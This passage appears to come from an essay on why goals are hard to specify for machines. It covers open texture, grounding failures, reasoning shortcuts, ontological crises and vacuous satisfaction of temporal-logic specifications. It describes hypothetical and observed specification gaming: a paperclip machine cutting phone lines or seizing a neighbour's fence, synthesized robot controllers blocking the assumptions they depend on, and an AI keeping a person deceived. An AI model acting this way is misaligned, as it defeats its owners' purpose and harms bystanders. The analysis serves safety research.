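Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because people use them inconsistently, and a more exact rule can fix this. Shapiro and Roberts suggest, for example, that people could agree to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. "Gold" may not be vague in practice, since chemists have precise tests for it. But if a substance passed all their tests and also emitted a new kind of radiation, chemists would have to revise the definition. No rule could have prevented this, because people define a concept only for the possibilities they have thought of.

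Many philosophers would object that "gold" names a natural kind. They think it refers to whatever shares gold's underlying nature, which scientists now identify by its atomic number, so scientific discovery will settle the strange cases. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on whether nature has such divisions, but they point out that classification also depends on people's purposes. For example, cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. The objection helps little with paperclips, since nobody expects scientists to discover a paperclip's hidden nature. Shapiro and Roberts find it intuitively correct that words for artifacts, such as "chair" and "car", have open texture.

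Ogleznev (2023), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, argues that unforeseen cases only partly explain why no definition is exhaustive, because open texture belongs to the concepts themselves. If he is right, an exhaustive definition would be impossible even if we could foresee every object that will ever exist.

People handle strange cases well enough once they arise. According to Shapiro and Roberts, a community can decide the case, let the word acquire two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". But somebody has to notice the case first, and a superintelligence that has found an easy way to make objects that may or may not count as paperclips might produce a great many before anyone notices.

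### Vehicles in the park

Lawmakers also write general rules for cases they have not seen. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly applies to a car, but Hart asked whether it also applies to bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He called the settled cases the core of the meaning of "vehicle" and the debatable ones its penumbra.

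Hart then considered a judge who picks out three features of an ordinary car: it normally runs on land, it can carry a person, and it can propel itself. If the judge treats these as necessary and sufficient for being a vehicle, the rule bans a child's electric car and allows bicycles. Hart denied that such a judge is being too logical, because logic determines what follows from an interpretation of a word but not which interpretation to choose. Courts have to make such choices. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court ruled that a law against moving stolen vehicles across state lines did not cover an aeroplane.

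In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart gave two reasons why nobody can write a rule that settles every case in advance. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and as a result their aim is partly undecided. Those who ban vehicles from a park, for example, have chosen quiet over the convenience of motorists, but they have never weighed quiet against the pleasure of children in toy electric cars. Rules for interpreting the ban reduce the doubt without removing it, because they also contain general terms that need interpreting.

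A judge can get certainty by freezing a word's meaning, but Hart objected that this settles future cases "in the dark". His objection also applies to an engineer who thinks a strict enough definition can settle anything. She could specify a test that returns yes or no for every possible arrangement of atoms, but it wouldn't settle whether people would want the objects that pass.

Greater intelligence would help with only one of Hart's two reasons. A superintelligence might foresee far more objects than any lawmaker could, but it could not discover what people want done about some new kind of object if they have not yet decided.

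Hart's critic Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, doubted that even the core is settled. As the legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2008) recounts, Fuller imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it would never move and so would hardly disturb the peace. If Fuller is right, an engineer cannot be fully sure about even the cases that seem clear when she writes the definition.

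Hart thought that a rule against killing works well despite its open texture, because few circumstances outweigh the importance of protecting life and lawmakers can state exceptions such as self-defence fairly simply. How much trouble open texture causes therefore depends on the subject of the rule. But his judgement depends on the range of circumstances in which people kill one another now, and a superintelligence might create very different ones.

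### Pedestrians

Carmakers already face this problem. ISO 26262, the car safety standard, assumes that engineers can completely specify what each piece of safety software must do. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) checked whether each of the standard's software requirements would work for components that learn from examples. One major obstacle was that nobody can write a complete specification for recognizing a pedestrian. They calculated that without a specification, about half of the standard's verification and testing methods no longer apply, even if engineers can understand how the component works.

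They tried describing a pedestrian as an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and standing. For a camera image I, they wrote this in first-order logic:

Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I · Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

Salay and Czarnecki offer this only as a sufficient condition, since it excludes a person who sits in a wheelchair, has lost an arm or has their head hidden behind something. Unlike the English description, the formula also does not require the head to be connected to anything and does not mention standing.

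A careful editor could repair those omissions, but not what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. To check the formula against an array of pixels, the car's computer needs definitions of "leg", "torso", "arm" and "head", and these are as hard to specify as "pedestrian". If an engineer defines a leg as a thigh, a knee and a shin, she then has to define each of those parts.

Jackson's method would end this regress with a designation, such as "l is a human leg". That works for human readers, who can already recognize legs. The computer has only the pixels, so the designation completes the document but gives the computer no way to tell which pixels show a leg.

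Salay and Czarnecki propose to make do with partial specifications. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one only rules some outputs out. They want engineers to write the strongest partial specification they can, and to add requirements for the examples used in training and testing, with better coverage of the more dangerous situations. For pedestrians, a partial specification could include:

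- **A necessary condition.** A pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall.
- **Invariants.** The answer must stay the same if the figure moves sideways in the image, or if snow starts to fall.
- **Context.** A figure in a shop window does not count, because it may be a mannequin.

Engineers can use such conditions to generate training examples and to check the component's answers while the car is moving. The conditions are not strictly true, since Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, stood 8 feet 11 inches. Salay and Czarnecki claim only that the height rule holds with high likelihood, which is reasonable for a car because cars do not change how tall people are.

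They also recommend replacing a hard concept with an easier one where possible. They think engineers can precisely specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" using radar and similar sensors, and a car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian. "Obstacle" has doubtful cases too, such as a drifting plastic bag, but a car that brakes for a bag usually does little harm. The replacement fails when the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to identify which one is a person.

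A later paper, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), bases reliability requirements for machine vision on human performance. In the snow example, the system would have to recognize a pedestrian through any snowfall in which a person still could. Nobody has to define a leg, because human judgement provides the standard. This works for pedestrians because people recognize them easily and mostly agree about them. But if a superintelligence invented a new kind of object, people might see it clearly and still disagree about whether it was a paperclip.

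## What connects a predicate to the world inside a machine?

People use a designation such as "l is a human leg" to decide when a predicate applies. A running machine has to apply the predicate by itself, so its engineers must build in something that connects the symbol to legs. They can program the machine to compute the predicate from sensor readings, train a neural network to recognize the things it covers, or tie it to a term in the machine's world model, its internal representation of how the world is and how it changes. With any of these methods, the machine's predicate may match the intended one in ordinary conditions but differ from it in others.

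### On the ground at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the 64 passengers and one of the six crew died. An A320 slows down on a runway with wheel brakes, thrust reversers (which direct engine thrust forwards) and ground spoilers (panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift). Reversers or ground spoilers that opened in mid-air could cause a crash, so the designers kept them locked until a computer determined that the aircraft was on the ground.

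According to the official accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) put online, the reversers opened only if the aircraft's weight had compressed the shock absorbers on both main landing gears, which required a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The ground spoilers rose if this condition held, or if the wheels on both main gears were turning faster than 72 knots. The crew could not override either lock, even in an emergency.

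The reasoning behind the spoiler lock fits Jackson's scheme. Let Loaded(t) mean that at time t both shock absorbers carry at least 6,300 kg, and Spinning(t) that the wheels on both main gears are turning faster than 72 knots.

- R: SpoilersFree(t) ⇔ OnGround(t)
- S: SpoilersFree(t) ⇔ Loaded(t) ∨ Spinning(t)
- E: OnGround(t) ⇔ Loaded(t) ∨ Spinning(t)

E and S entail R, because both equate their left-hand side with the same condition. E claims that if the shock absorbers are loaded or the wheels are spinning, the aircraft is on the ground. This is why the spoilers stay down in flight, and nothing in the accident report casts doubt on the claim. E also claims that whenever the aircraft is on the ground, the shock absorbers are loaded or the wheels are spinning, which was false at Warsaw.

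The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and had added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also banked to the right against a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but at that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight. The flight recorder registered the left gear nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The reversers and spoilers unlocked only then, with 1,275 metres left. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after that. The report gives conflicting conditions for the brakes to work. One passage mentions a wheel speed of 72 knots, and another mentions a fraction of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates.

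The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots. The investigators put its average deceleration during the rollout at about 2.1 metres per second squared. At that rate, if it had started braking at first contact, at 170 knots, it would have stopped in roughly 1,800 of the 2,030 metres available. This estimate is rough because wheels that carry little weight grip a wet runway poorly.

It is not obvious whether the aircraft was "on the ground" during those nine seconds. The crew thought both gears had touched down. The left gear's touchdown was recorded only when a switch on its shock absorber closed, so the left wheels may have met the runway earlier. Like the valve indicator at Three Mile Island, the system measured something that normally accompanies the condition people cared about.

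The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident. The tailwind was well over the 10-knot limit, the aircraft touched down too far along the runway, and the pilots could still have aborted the landing. The report lists the design of the braking system only as a factor that affected the crew's actions. The false assumption made a bad landing worse. If the designers had required a smaller load, the spoilers would have unlocked sooner, but the test would also have been met in more cases where the aircraft was only skimming the runway or bouncing off it.

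### Reasoning shortcuts

Engineers cannot define a pedestrian's legs in terms of pixels, so they train neural networks on examples. A neurosymbolic system combines such a network with written rules. The network assigns truth values to predicates about an image, which researchers call concepts, and a logical component applies the rules to them to derive an answer. For most of these systems, people label each image with only the correct answer, because labelling every concept is expensive. Training therefore rewards the network for any concepts that lead to that answer.

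Suppose a car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light ahead. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights will still make the car stop whenever it should. But if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance and add a rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will then drive at pedestrians too.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines this kind of failure as a reasoning shortcut. A network has learned a shortcut if it fits the training answers as well as any network could, but its concepts differ from those that produced the data. More training on the same data cannot remove a shortcut, because the network already has the best possible score.

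A small case from their experiments can be solved by hand. A network sees pictures of two handwritten digits and has to give their sum. The training data contain only three kinds of pair: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. Write α(0) for the digit that the network reports when it sees a 0, and so on. Every sum is right if

α(0) + α(1) = 1
α(0) + α(2) = 2
α(1) + α(3) = 4

The first equation means α(0) is either 0 or 1. If it is 0, the equations give the intended reading of all four digits. If it is 1, then α(1) = 0, α(2) = 1 and α(3) = 4, so the network misreads every digit but still gets all three sums right. Millions more pictures of the same three pairs would not reveal the error, but a pair of zeros would, because the network would output 2 as their sum.

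Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neurosymbolic system on these sums and measured their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number out of 100. One system scored 99.5 on the sums and about zero on the digits.

Training the systems on products as well solved the problem, because the shortcut gets some products wrong. It reads 0 and 2 as 1 and 1, which gives a product of 1 instead of 0. With both tasks, all three systems scored above 98 on the digits. An extra rule helped here, although no extra axiom could fix the meaning of "Paperclip" in the engineer's description of her store. It helped because the computer itself adds and multiplies, so nobody can reinterpret "plus", and because people had supplied the correct answer for each actual picture.

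### Counting the unintended solutions

Marconato and colleagues also derived a formula for the number of solutions. Let g be the true combination of concepts in an image, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β the function that derives an answer from a combination by the rules. The solutions are all the mappings α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The intended solution, α(g) = g for every g, satisfies this condition. Every other solution is a shortcut. The count assumes that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the answer.

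If the data include every combination of concepts and the network is flexible enough to learn any mapping, we can calculate the number of solutions. Suppose n combinations lead to a particular answer. For each of them, the network can output any of the n and still get the answer right, which gives nⁿ possibilities. Multiplying these numbers over all the answers gives the total. For example, the task might be to determine whether the number of ones among three bits is odd or even. Four combinations of bits are odd and four are even, so even with complete data there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 solutions, of which 65,535 are shortcuts.

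For the rules in the most realistic of the experiments, the formula gives a number with about 900 digits. The experiment used BDD-OIA, a collection of frames from videos of real driving, with 16,000 frames for training. The system had to choose among moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right, based on 21 concepts such as "green light", "person" and "solid line on the left".

The experiments used DeepProbLog, a system that guarantees its answers obey the rules. They compared ordinary training with two remedies: labeling the concepts in the training images, and adding a penalty that discouraged the network from using only a few values of its concepts.

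| Training on BDD-OIA | F1 score for actions | F1 score for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With the penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With labelled concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

The network that learned only from actions chose them about as well as the others, but its concepts were much worse. For some actions, it reported the same combination of concepts whatever the image showed. Some of its errors must have been ordinary mistakes, because a score of 71 is far below the perfect fit that the definition of a shortcut requires. The labels for concepts about left turns were also poor, which limited the performance of every version. Still, labelling concepts raised the score by 21 points, which suggests that the correct actions had left the meaning of the concepts largely undetermined.

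### Remedies, and the results of 2025 and 2026

The most successful remedy in simple tasks was to change the network so that it reads each item separately and in the same way. If such a network adds two identical digits c, its reading of each, α(c), must satisfy α(c) + α(c) = 2c, so α(c) has to be c. Marconato and colleagues tested this on digit sums with all 100 possible pairs. Depending on the system, between 83 and 100 per cent of the well-trained networks had learned shortcuts without the change, and none had with it.

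When Marconato and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 100 pairs, the shortcuts came back. Labelling the digits 4 and 9 should in theory have settled the meaning of all ten, because the sums then determine the rest. In practice, the labels barely helped two of the three systems and raised the third to a digit score of only 21.5. Combining the labels with the penalty brought one system to 98.6 but left another at 41.5. The researchers concluded that there was no general recipe.

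*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, includes a more general result. If several combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, and the network can learn any mapping, then some network makes no errors in its answers while its error on the concepts is as large as you like. This matters for safety proofs. Engineers might prove that a car never moves while Pedestrian(x) is true of something in front of it. If the network's version of this predicate is false of some pedestrians, the proof is correct but the car can still hit them. The introduction adds, in favour of these systems, that shortcuts do no harm if people need only the answers and never use the concepts for another task.

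In principle, engineers can check before training whether their rules allow shortcuts. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) wrote a program that searches for alternative solutions. They proved that deciding whether any exist is a problem with no known method that is fast in every case. On their eight test tasks, however, the search took less than a second. It stopped after finding 10,000 solutions, and it reached this limit on both driving tasks even when each network output had to stand for a different concept. They used only a few made-up examples of each driving rule, so a full training set might exclude many of these solutions.

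They then tried to remove the shortcuts by adding facts of the form "this output means this concept", using two methods to choose the facts. At least one method worked on seven of the eight tasks, though on one of these it worked in only 80 per cent of attempts. For BDD-OIA, people had to state the meaning of all 21 of the network's outputs. Neither method worked on the other driving task.

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, two of the same researchers, Takemura and Inoue (2026), describe a shortcut in logical terms, as an interpretation that makes every rule true but is not the intended one. The stock database illustrated this kind of misreading, and here it occurs in working systems that nobody designed to produce it. Takemura and colleagues trace many shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. "Pedestrian" and "red light" can trade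 places because the rule treats them alike, much as the paperclip and the cardboard box could in the relabelling proof.

Researchers are still looking for a remedy that works everywhere. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) proposes giving the network background knowledge about which combinations of concepts are plausible. Another idea is to have the concepts labeled by a model trained on both images and text. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) found that these models were not yet accurate enough to replace experts, though it predicted that they would improve. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (November 2026) still listed shared meaning between the network and the rules as a challenge for the field.

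### When the world model changes

A more capable machine would combine many observations into a world model and use it to predict the results of its actions. An engineer could then state a goal about paperclips, as the model represents them, instead of the readings of a counter. If a moth broke the light beam across the conveyor belt, the machine could work out that a moth had done it and that the number of paperclips had not changed. But the goal would depend on a model that the machine will keep improving.

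In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) considers agents whose goals refer to states or objects in their ontology, his term for an agent's model of its environment. If such an agent replaces its ontology with a better one, its goal may have no definite meaning in the new terms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent has to resolve it before it can plan again, so he argues that designers need a well-defined procedure for doing this, and he evaluates some possible approaches on examples.

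A simple procedure would compare how the two models behave. Suppose a machine's old model allows a box of paperclips to be either empty, with a value of 0, or full, with a value of 1. A crude scale under the box reads "light" or "heavy". The old model predicts "light" for an empty box and "heavy" for a full one. The new model allows boxes to be partly full, and it predicts that a quarter-full box will read "heavy" a quarter of the time. As far as the scale is concerned, a quarter-full box behaves like a 25 per cent chance of a full box in the old model. The machine can therefore give each new state s the average value of the old states t that imitate it:

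V_new(s) = Σ P(t | s) × V_old(t)

Here P(t | s) is the share of the old state t in the mixture that behaves like s. A quarter-full box has a value of ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0 = 0.25.

The machine now has a definite goal again, but perhaps not the one its owner would choose. Under this goal, four quarter-full boxes are worth as much as one full box, although the owner's customers may buy only full ones. A box of gravel that always reads "heavy" is worth as much as a full box of paperclips. The calculation used the scale's behaviour but not the owner's reasons for wanting paperclips. Better instruments would detect the gravel, but they would not show what a half-empty box is worth to the owner.

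### The diamond maximizer

Paperclips are an awkward example because people disagree about what counts as one even when they know everything about the object. To avoid this problem, Yudkowsky (2015) asks in *Diamond maximizer*, a page on the website Arbital, how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given an impossibly large computer. Diamond seems to have an exact definition in physics. The companion page *ontology identification* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

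Even this goal depends on a particular model of the world. The companion page presents a hypothetical agent that can describe the universe only with the classical physics of 1900, in which atoms have no nuclei and obey no quantum laws. The question in *ontology identification* is whether such an agent, placed in the real universe, would fill it with diamonds.

The agent's hypotheses can contain only classical atoms, but its observations come from a quantum world. One hypothesis that would fit those observations is that classical atoms form a gigantic computer that simulates quantum physics. Under that hypothesis, the diamonds in jewellery would be patterns of data in the simulation. They would contain no carbon atoms in the agent's sense, so the agent would have no reason to make more of them.

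An agent that could learn nuclear physics would avoid this absurdity but would still have to translate its goal. Suppose it originally defined carbon by its atomic weight of about 12. It then discovers that atoms of the same element can have different weights, and that a heavy form of carbon, carbon-14, weighs almost exactly the same as ordinary nitrogen. It could keep defining carbon by weight and exclude carbon-14, or define it by chemical behaviour and include carbon-14. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* takes the second course, counting any nucleus with six protons "and any number of neutrons" as carbon. Most chemists would agree, but they would be relying on their purposes in classifying atoms, which the agent's old definition did not include.

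The page also lets engineers choose any exact definition, provided they are confident that it has no unforeseen maximum at something people would not regard as diamond. This condition brings back the difficulties of defining a paperclip. The example still isolates one part of the problem, which is that a definition can be exact in one model of the world and have no clear meaning in the next.

### The pointers problem

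In these examples, the machine translates a goal from its old model of the world into its new one. But when a machine serves people, the goal starts out in their model, which they may never have written down. John Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values are a function of latent variables in people's models. A latent variable is something a model contains but nobody observes directly, such as whether a friend is happy.

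Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what he wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. He would much prefer the world without it. But he cannot examine a whole world, so unless the AI already treats the genocide as important enough to point out, he will probably miss it and rank the two worlds about equally. Because his rankings depend on what he sees, they can fail to capture his preference about what is actually happening.

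The AI therefore has to find whatever in its own model corresponds to the variable in the person's head. If the AI knows much more than the person, its model may divide the world differently, and sometimes nothing in it will correspond to that variable. Suppose somebody wants the ghosts of his ancestors to be at peace, but there are no ghosts. The AI might drop the goal, look after the graves, or keep him believing that the ghosts are content, and it could not work out which he would want by learning more physics.

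Translation may still be possible. People with very different beliefs about physics can trade diamonds, and a jeweller and a chemist rarely disagree about which stones are real diamonds. Whether a machine could do as well depends largely on how similar its concepts are to ours.

### Do capable learners arrive at the same concepts?

Wentworth has also suggested a reason for optimism, the natural abstraction hypothesis. Almost nothing about any single molecule in a canister of gas affects a person across the room. A few summaries, such as temperature and pressure, contain nearly everything that matters at that distance. If most of the world is like this, any learner that predicts well will find the same summaries, and these will be the concepts that people already use. The hypothesis is close to Lewis's view that some collections of objects are more natural than others, and adds that learning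 machines will find the natural ones.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They observed that networks seem to represent data in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text. If the hypothesis is right, a future system would probably have a concept much like our "paperclip", and a specification could use it.

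Researchers test this by giving the same items to two networks. Each network turns an item into a long list of numbers, which the researchers treat as a point in space. A local measure of similarity counts how many of an item's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks' spaces. A global measure, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items in one network with the pattern in the other, and gives a score between 0 and 1.

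*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that networks are converging "already overwhelming", and counts similarities between networks and the human brain as part of that evidence. It adds that researchers disagree on what the networks are converging towards.

Other results from 2026 are less favourable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026), as summarized in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), corrected the measurements for chance similarity. Scores can rise by chance when networks are larger or when a comparison covers many layers of each network. The paper estimated this effect by shuffling the items, so that any remaining similarity was accidental. After the correction, the global measures no longer rose much with network size, but the local measures still did. Larger networks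 increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

This difference matters for grounding a predicate. Agreement about neighbours suggests that two systems would both place a new paperclip among other paperclips. But a predicate also needs a boundary, and one natural way to draw it is by distance from typical examples. Two systems that disagree about distances could agree on every ordinary paperclip and still draw the boundary in different places.

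The negative result about global similarity may not hold. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result can come from how the correction treats the highest score among many layers, and concludes that global convergence is still an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models were most similar in the stages that process their input, and on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models had an average CKA similarity score of 0.864, against 0.612 for trained ones. The paper concludes that training makes models less alike, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared designs and shared data. However, the comparison relies on the kind of global measure that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable without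 a correction.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a separate, philosophical objection that convergence does not establish what a representation is about unless some further criterion fixes its content. For example, two of the networks that confuse pedestrians with red lights could agree perfectly, because the same rule and data allow both to learn the same shortcut. In experiments by Marconato and colleagues, systems of different designs did learn similar shortcuts, such as using only three labels to read ten digits. Convergence on the intended concepts requires training that depends on the differences people care about.

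The optimists have a good answer for many everyday concepts. A system that has to predict many things about streets, rather than only decide when to stop, will benefit from distinguishing pedestrians from red lights, because they behave so differently. This is like adding products to sums, but on a much larger scale. General-purpose models learn from far more varied tasks than BDD-OIA provides, so a capable system would probably misunderstand ordinary things less badly than the shortcuts in small neurosymbolic systems suggest.

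A system can have the right concept without having a goal that refers to it. A capable system in a factory would probably have separate concepts for paperclips, objects that its owner would call paperclips, and objects that the counter registers as paperclips. It needs all three to predict what happens in the factory, and on an ordinary day all three apply to exactly the same objects. An engineer who wants the goal to refer to the first concept needs more than ordinary examples to select it, because those fit the other two equally well. Tests of convergence use existing images and texts, so they provide little evidence about whether a system's concepts would still match ours for objects it had invented itself.

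## How can a system satisfy a specification and defeat its purpose?

Kaindl and Ferdigg expected loopholes to come from grounding, but a specification can have loopholes even when every predicate is grounded correctly. Suppose an engineer's machine applies "paperclip", "order" and "delivery" to exactly the things that she would, and no longer counts moths or specks of metal. It can still satisfy her specification and defeat its purpose, because the specification may permit behaviour that she would have forbidden if she had thought of it.

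### One order and its repairs

Engineers often describe behaviour over time in linear temporal logic, which treats a run of a system as an endless sequence of moments. The formula G p means p is true at every moment from now on, and F p means p is true now or at some later moment. The formula p → q means "if p then q" and is false only when p is true and q is false.

A factory owner wants customers to get the paperclips they order, so the engineer writes

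G(Order → F Deliver)

Suppose the specification is that whenever an order arrives, the machine must eventually deliver a paperclip. If the machine cuts the telephone line, no order ever arrives, so the condition is never met and the specification is satisfied. Meeting "if A then B" by making sure that A never happens is called vacuous satisfaction.

A machine that leaves the telephone alone could still deliver after a century, because F sets no deadline. Nobody could ever prove that it had broken the specification, since it might still deliver later. If a thousand customers order on Monday, a single paperclip on Friday satisfies the formula for all of them. The machine could also strip the factory's wiring to get metal.

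The engineer starts with the delays. She numbers the orders and adds a deadline of seven days:

G(Order(n) → F≤7 Deliver(n))

The specification now requires a separate delivery for every order within a week. But in a week when steel runs out, late delivery no longer satisfies it, so the machine can satisfy it only by blocking orders.

She could add G F Order, which requires orders to keep arriving forever. The machine can satisfy this by placing an order with itself once a year. She could instead forbid it to close any channel through which customers order. It could still reduce orders by charging a million dollars for a paperclip or persuading offices to give up paper. If she forbids everything that reduces the number of orders, she also forbids improvements she wants, such as a more durable paperclip, because customers who own durable paperclips order fewer. The machine applies both prohibitions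 exactly as she meant them, so better grounding would not help.

Specifying how the machine may get its wire is just as troublesome. If she forbids it to dismantle the factory, it can take the neighbour's fence. If she forbids it to take anything without paying, it can buy up steel that a hospital needs. If she forbids it to change anything except the supply of paperclips, it can't deliver them, because the delivery van would use fuel. AI researchers have long known related difficulties as the frame problem and the qualification problem.

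### A specification that can be finished

People can sometimes finish patching a specification. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, but specifies only that no number in the output may be larger than the next. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order.

The programmer adds that the output must be as long as the input. Given 3, 1, 2, the program can still return 0, 0, 0. She adds that every number in the output must come from the input, but the program can still return 1, 1, 1. She then requires each number to appear as often in the output as in the input. Now the only permitted output is 1, 2, 3, and every other input also has exactly one permitted output.

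This works because the purpose of sorting concerns only the relation between two lists, which mathematics can describe completely, whereas the paperclip order concerns customers, neighbours and steel. Even the finished sorting specification doesn't limit how long the program runs or rule out deleting other files to make room. Programmers can usually ignore these omissions because ordinary sorting programs don't search for files to delete.

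### Controllers that break their own assumptions

The trick with the telephone line has an exact counterpart in reactive synthesis, where software constructs a controller automatically from a formal specification. Engineers write down what the controller must guarantee and what they assume about its environment. The usual specification has the form

Assumptions → Guarantees

A controller has no obligations in an environment that breaks the assumptions in its specification. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

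One formal example is a service that grants requests. The specification assumes that users never permanently stop making requests and never repeat a request before the controller has granted it. If these assumptions hold, the controller must grant each request at the next moment. A controller that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because after one request the users must either ask again without a grant or stop asking permanently, and both break an assumption.

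Synthesis tools do produce such controllers. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019), Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck describe a maze with two rows and three columns, where only the middle column connects the rows. (GR(1) is a restricted part of linear temporal logic for which synthesis is fast.) A robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The specification assumes that a second robot keeps visiting the other two corners, and therefore always clears the middle eventually.

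Given this problem, a synthesis tool called slugs produced a strategy in which the first robot waits until the second robot has moved to the upper row, then drives to the lower left corner and stays there forever. The second robot can never visit that corner again, so the assumption is false and the first robot no longer has to visit anything. If the second robot is slow to start, the first one parks in the middle passage instead.

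Majumdar and colleagues tried five sizes of maze, and the standard algorithm blocked the second robot in all of them. The algorithm accepts any strategy that makes the if-then formula true, whether or not it blocks the second robot, and the blocking strategies were much smaller. In the widest maze, the blocking strategy had 397 states, while one that did the job properly had 14,259.

The same problem occurs outside mazes. In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (2016), Maoz and Ringert examined 79 specifications and found that it was common for a specification to let the controller win by making the assumptions about its environment fail.

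### Repairs for synthesis

Bloem and colleagues discuss one repair, which is roughly to fail a controller if it breaks a guarantee while the environment still satisfies the assumptions made about it. A controller that never grants anything fails under this rule, because it breaks its guarantee before the users have broken an assumption. But the rule doesn't work if the guarantee is to grant each request *eventually*. The grant might still come, so there is no moment at which the controller has definitely broken that guarantee.

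*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) defines assumptions more strictly, allowing one only if the environment can satisfy it whatever the controller does. Under this definition, the specification for the service would be invalid, because users who never get a grant cannot satisfy both assumptions. Bloem and colleagues call a condition of this kind "rather strong". As with Jackson's domain assumptions, few assumptions would meet it if the controller were a superintelligence.

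Software that computes assumptions needs the same care. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023) points out that an assumption can be strong enough for the controller to succeed, yet the controller may still be able to make it false.

*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015), by Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, ranks controllers by how well they cooperate with their environment. In one example, whenever a customer's computer breaks, an IT provider must eventually deliver a new one or send a technician to repair the old one. This obligation applies only if every traffic blockade on the way to the customer eventually clears, so the provider can satisfy the contract without doing any of this work by blocking the road forever.

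The ranking puts this behaviour below every other way of satisfying the contract. At the highest level the provider can reach, it leaves the road open and delivers a new computer at every moment, whether or not the old one is broken. This is much better for other drivers, but no IT provider would want to do it. The ranking depends only on the assumptions and guarantees in the contract, which doesn't mention the cost of computers.

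Majumdar and colleagues require that, at every point, the second robot can still satisfy the assumptions about it. Their algorithm finds a strategy in which the robots take turns in the middle passage. It took about ten times as long as the standard algorithm in the mazes with added rows. They acknowledge that it relies on the environment being as flexible as the model says. For example, if the second robot had to return to the lower left corner to recharge before going on, the first robot could be in its way. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (2024), Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert also synthesize controllers that never prevent an assumption from holding.

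These repairs protect only what the engineers wrote down. In the paperclip factory, they would keep the telephone line open because orders are in the specification, but they would not protect the neighbour's fence.

### Vacuous passes in hardware verification

Vacuous satisfaction also happens by accident. Hardware engineers use model checkers, programs that determine whether every possible run of a design satisfies a formula. A check that a chip eventually grants every request might pass because a design error prevents any request from arriving.

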